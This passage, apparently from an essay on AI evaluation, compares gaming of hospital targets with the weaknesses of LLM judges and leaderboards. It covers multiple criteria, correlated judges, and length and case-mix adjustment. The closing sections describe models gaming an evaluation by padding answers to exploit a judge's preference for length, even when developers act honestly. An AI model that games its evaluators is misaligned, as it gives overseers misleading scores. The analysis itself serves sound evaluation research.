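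Inspectors who visit a hospital can learn from nurses that managers cancelled operations before the week in which performance was measured. An auditor cannot rely on a model's transcripts to reveal that its developer trained it on arena prompts, and so has to talk to the developer's staff.

### Several measures instead of one

If there is only one measure, all the effort can go into raising it, but when there are several, a tactic that raises one score may lower another. For example, padding an answer might raise its completeness score and lower its concision score, and a reader who sees both will notice the trade-off.

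Thomas and Uminsky give two examples from business. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours, which rewarded time spent, much as some judges reward length. The firm replaced that measure with seven criteria, including quality of work and client service. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, measured performance over three time horizons. Thomas and Uminsky report no results from either change, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show that it works.

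The English health service's star ratings covered about 50 kinds of targets, but officials reduced them to one score, so trusts could still concentrate on the targets that affected it most. Thomas and Uminsky therefore advise against reducing a set of measures to a single number. This advice is hard to apply to a leaderboard, because readers want to know which model is first. Publishing raw and adjusted arena rankings side by side is a modest way to follow it.

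Separate scores are already common in commercial tools. Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* (2026) lists more than 20 ready-made measures, including ones for safety, unsupported claims and whether an agent completed its task. A judge can also write pass-or-fail tests for a particular case and grade each separately. In the auditing guidance, Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate evaluator so that polished writing does not raise the mark for accuracy. Psychologists call this spillover a halo effect.

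A judge asked to mark several criteria may not measure them separately. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested on Arena-Hard how much of a judge's overall verdict could be explained by its marks on the stated criteria, and whether those criteria measured different things. For most criteria, the correlations between the underlying factors exceeded 0.93. A judge whose marks for correctness, completeness and style move together this closely is in effect reporting one impression several times. If length improves that impression, longer answers will get higher marks on every criterion.

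Splitting the criteria among separate requests may help, but it can change the verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then with the rule inside a longer list. One response encouraged a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin, a sleep aid, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this response broke a rule on regulated advice when shown only that rule, but found no violation when shown the full list. When a judge's two verdicts conflicted, the judge had almost always been more lenient with the full list, and conflicts became more common as the number of rules grew. Further training and clearer rules reliably helped, but prompting for structured reasoning did not.

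Scores may fall when an evaluator replaces one overall judgement with separate criteria, even though the answers have not changed. The stricter scores are not necessarily correct, so the evaluator needs to check the new procedure separately against human labels.

Adding judges runs into a related problem. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If the random errors of *k* equally good judges correlate at *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of

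$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth about 1.6. The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. A preference for long answers that all ten share does not shrink at all, however many judges join the panel. NUS AICET found that a small set of human labels gave better results than a panel of all 14 models, which suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should pay for some labels before adding more judges.

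This is the most clearly borrowed of the five remedies, because Thomas and Uminsky took it from writing on business management. It is also the one most tested on AI judges, and the tests mainly show that several measures easily turn into one.

### Adjustment for case mix

A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than one that treats mild cases, even if its care is better. Case-mix adjustment, also called risk adjustment, estimates how many deaths to expect given the patients' age and condition, then compares the actual number with that estimate.

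Bevan and Hood are less hopeful about this remedy. The necessary data existed for only a few procedures, such as adult heart surgery, and the government missed its commitment to publish adjusted death rates from 2004. Death rates for individual surgeons rest on very few deaths. A surgeon who performs 100 operations with a 2% risk of death should expect two deaths, and one more death would raise the rate by half. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that publishing such rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. Bevan and Hood doubt that risk adjustment can solve this, because it cannot remove the effect of chance on such small numbers.

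AI evaluators can often avoid the problem by giving models the same prompts. Every model on AlpacaEval answers the same 805 instructions, and both models in an arena battle answer the same prompt, as if two hospitals could each treat the same patient. Refusing difficult prompts also does not help a model's record, because a refusal counts as an answer and usually loses. In an arena, however, a model retired early has faced older prompts and weaker opponents than one still active. The Bradley–Terry formula adjusts for the opponents but not for changes in what people ask.

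Length control and style control resemble risk adjustment mathematically, since all three use a regression to predict results under equal conditions. But patients are ill before the hospital treats them, whereas a model produces the length of its own answer, which is why the bad-control objection arises. Adjusting for length is more like adjusting a hospital's death rate for the number of tests its doctors ordered. The equivalent of adjusting for case mix is adjusting for the prompt's subject and difficulty, which AlpacaEval's instruction term partly does.

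AlpacaEval's developers took their method from mediation analysis, not from hospital statistics, though it resembles the methods used there. Unlike most of the other practices, it has been tested directly on language models. The tests found that it made scores less sensitive to instructions about length but also removed some of the credit for fuller answers.

### Where hospitals and language models differ

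A hospital manager knows the target and may lose a job for missing it. Training, rather than the risk of dismissal, changes a language model's behavior, and padding can spread through its answers without anyone intending it. The threat of a surprise inspection can therefore directly affect only the people who choose the training data, the reward and the version to release.

Those people do have something at stake, mainly their company's reputation and sales. But their incentives differ from those in the English system, which relied heavily on shame. Shame works only if low scores are public, and a trust could not withdraw a zero-star rating. A developer who can test 27 versions in private and publish one benefits from a high rank with little risk of embarrassment from a low one.

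Bevan and Hood sort managers by motive, from those who volunteer their own failures to those who falsify records to hide what they do. The same types can describe AI developers. Most developers who reward long answers are probably "honest triers", who broadly share the evaluator's aims and do not manipulate the data. Honest triers would not game a hospital's figures, but they can produce a model that games an evaluation, because the training algorithm can exploit a weakness in the score without any misconduct on their part. Audits that look only for misconduct would miss this, so an evaluator also has to check the answers of developers who have followed every rule.
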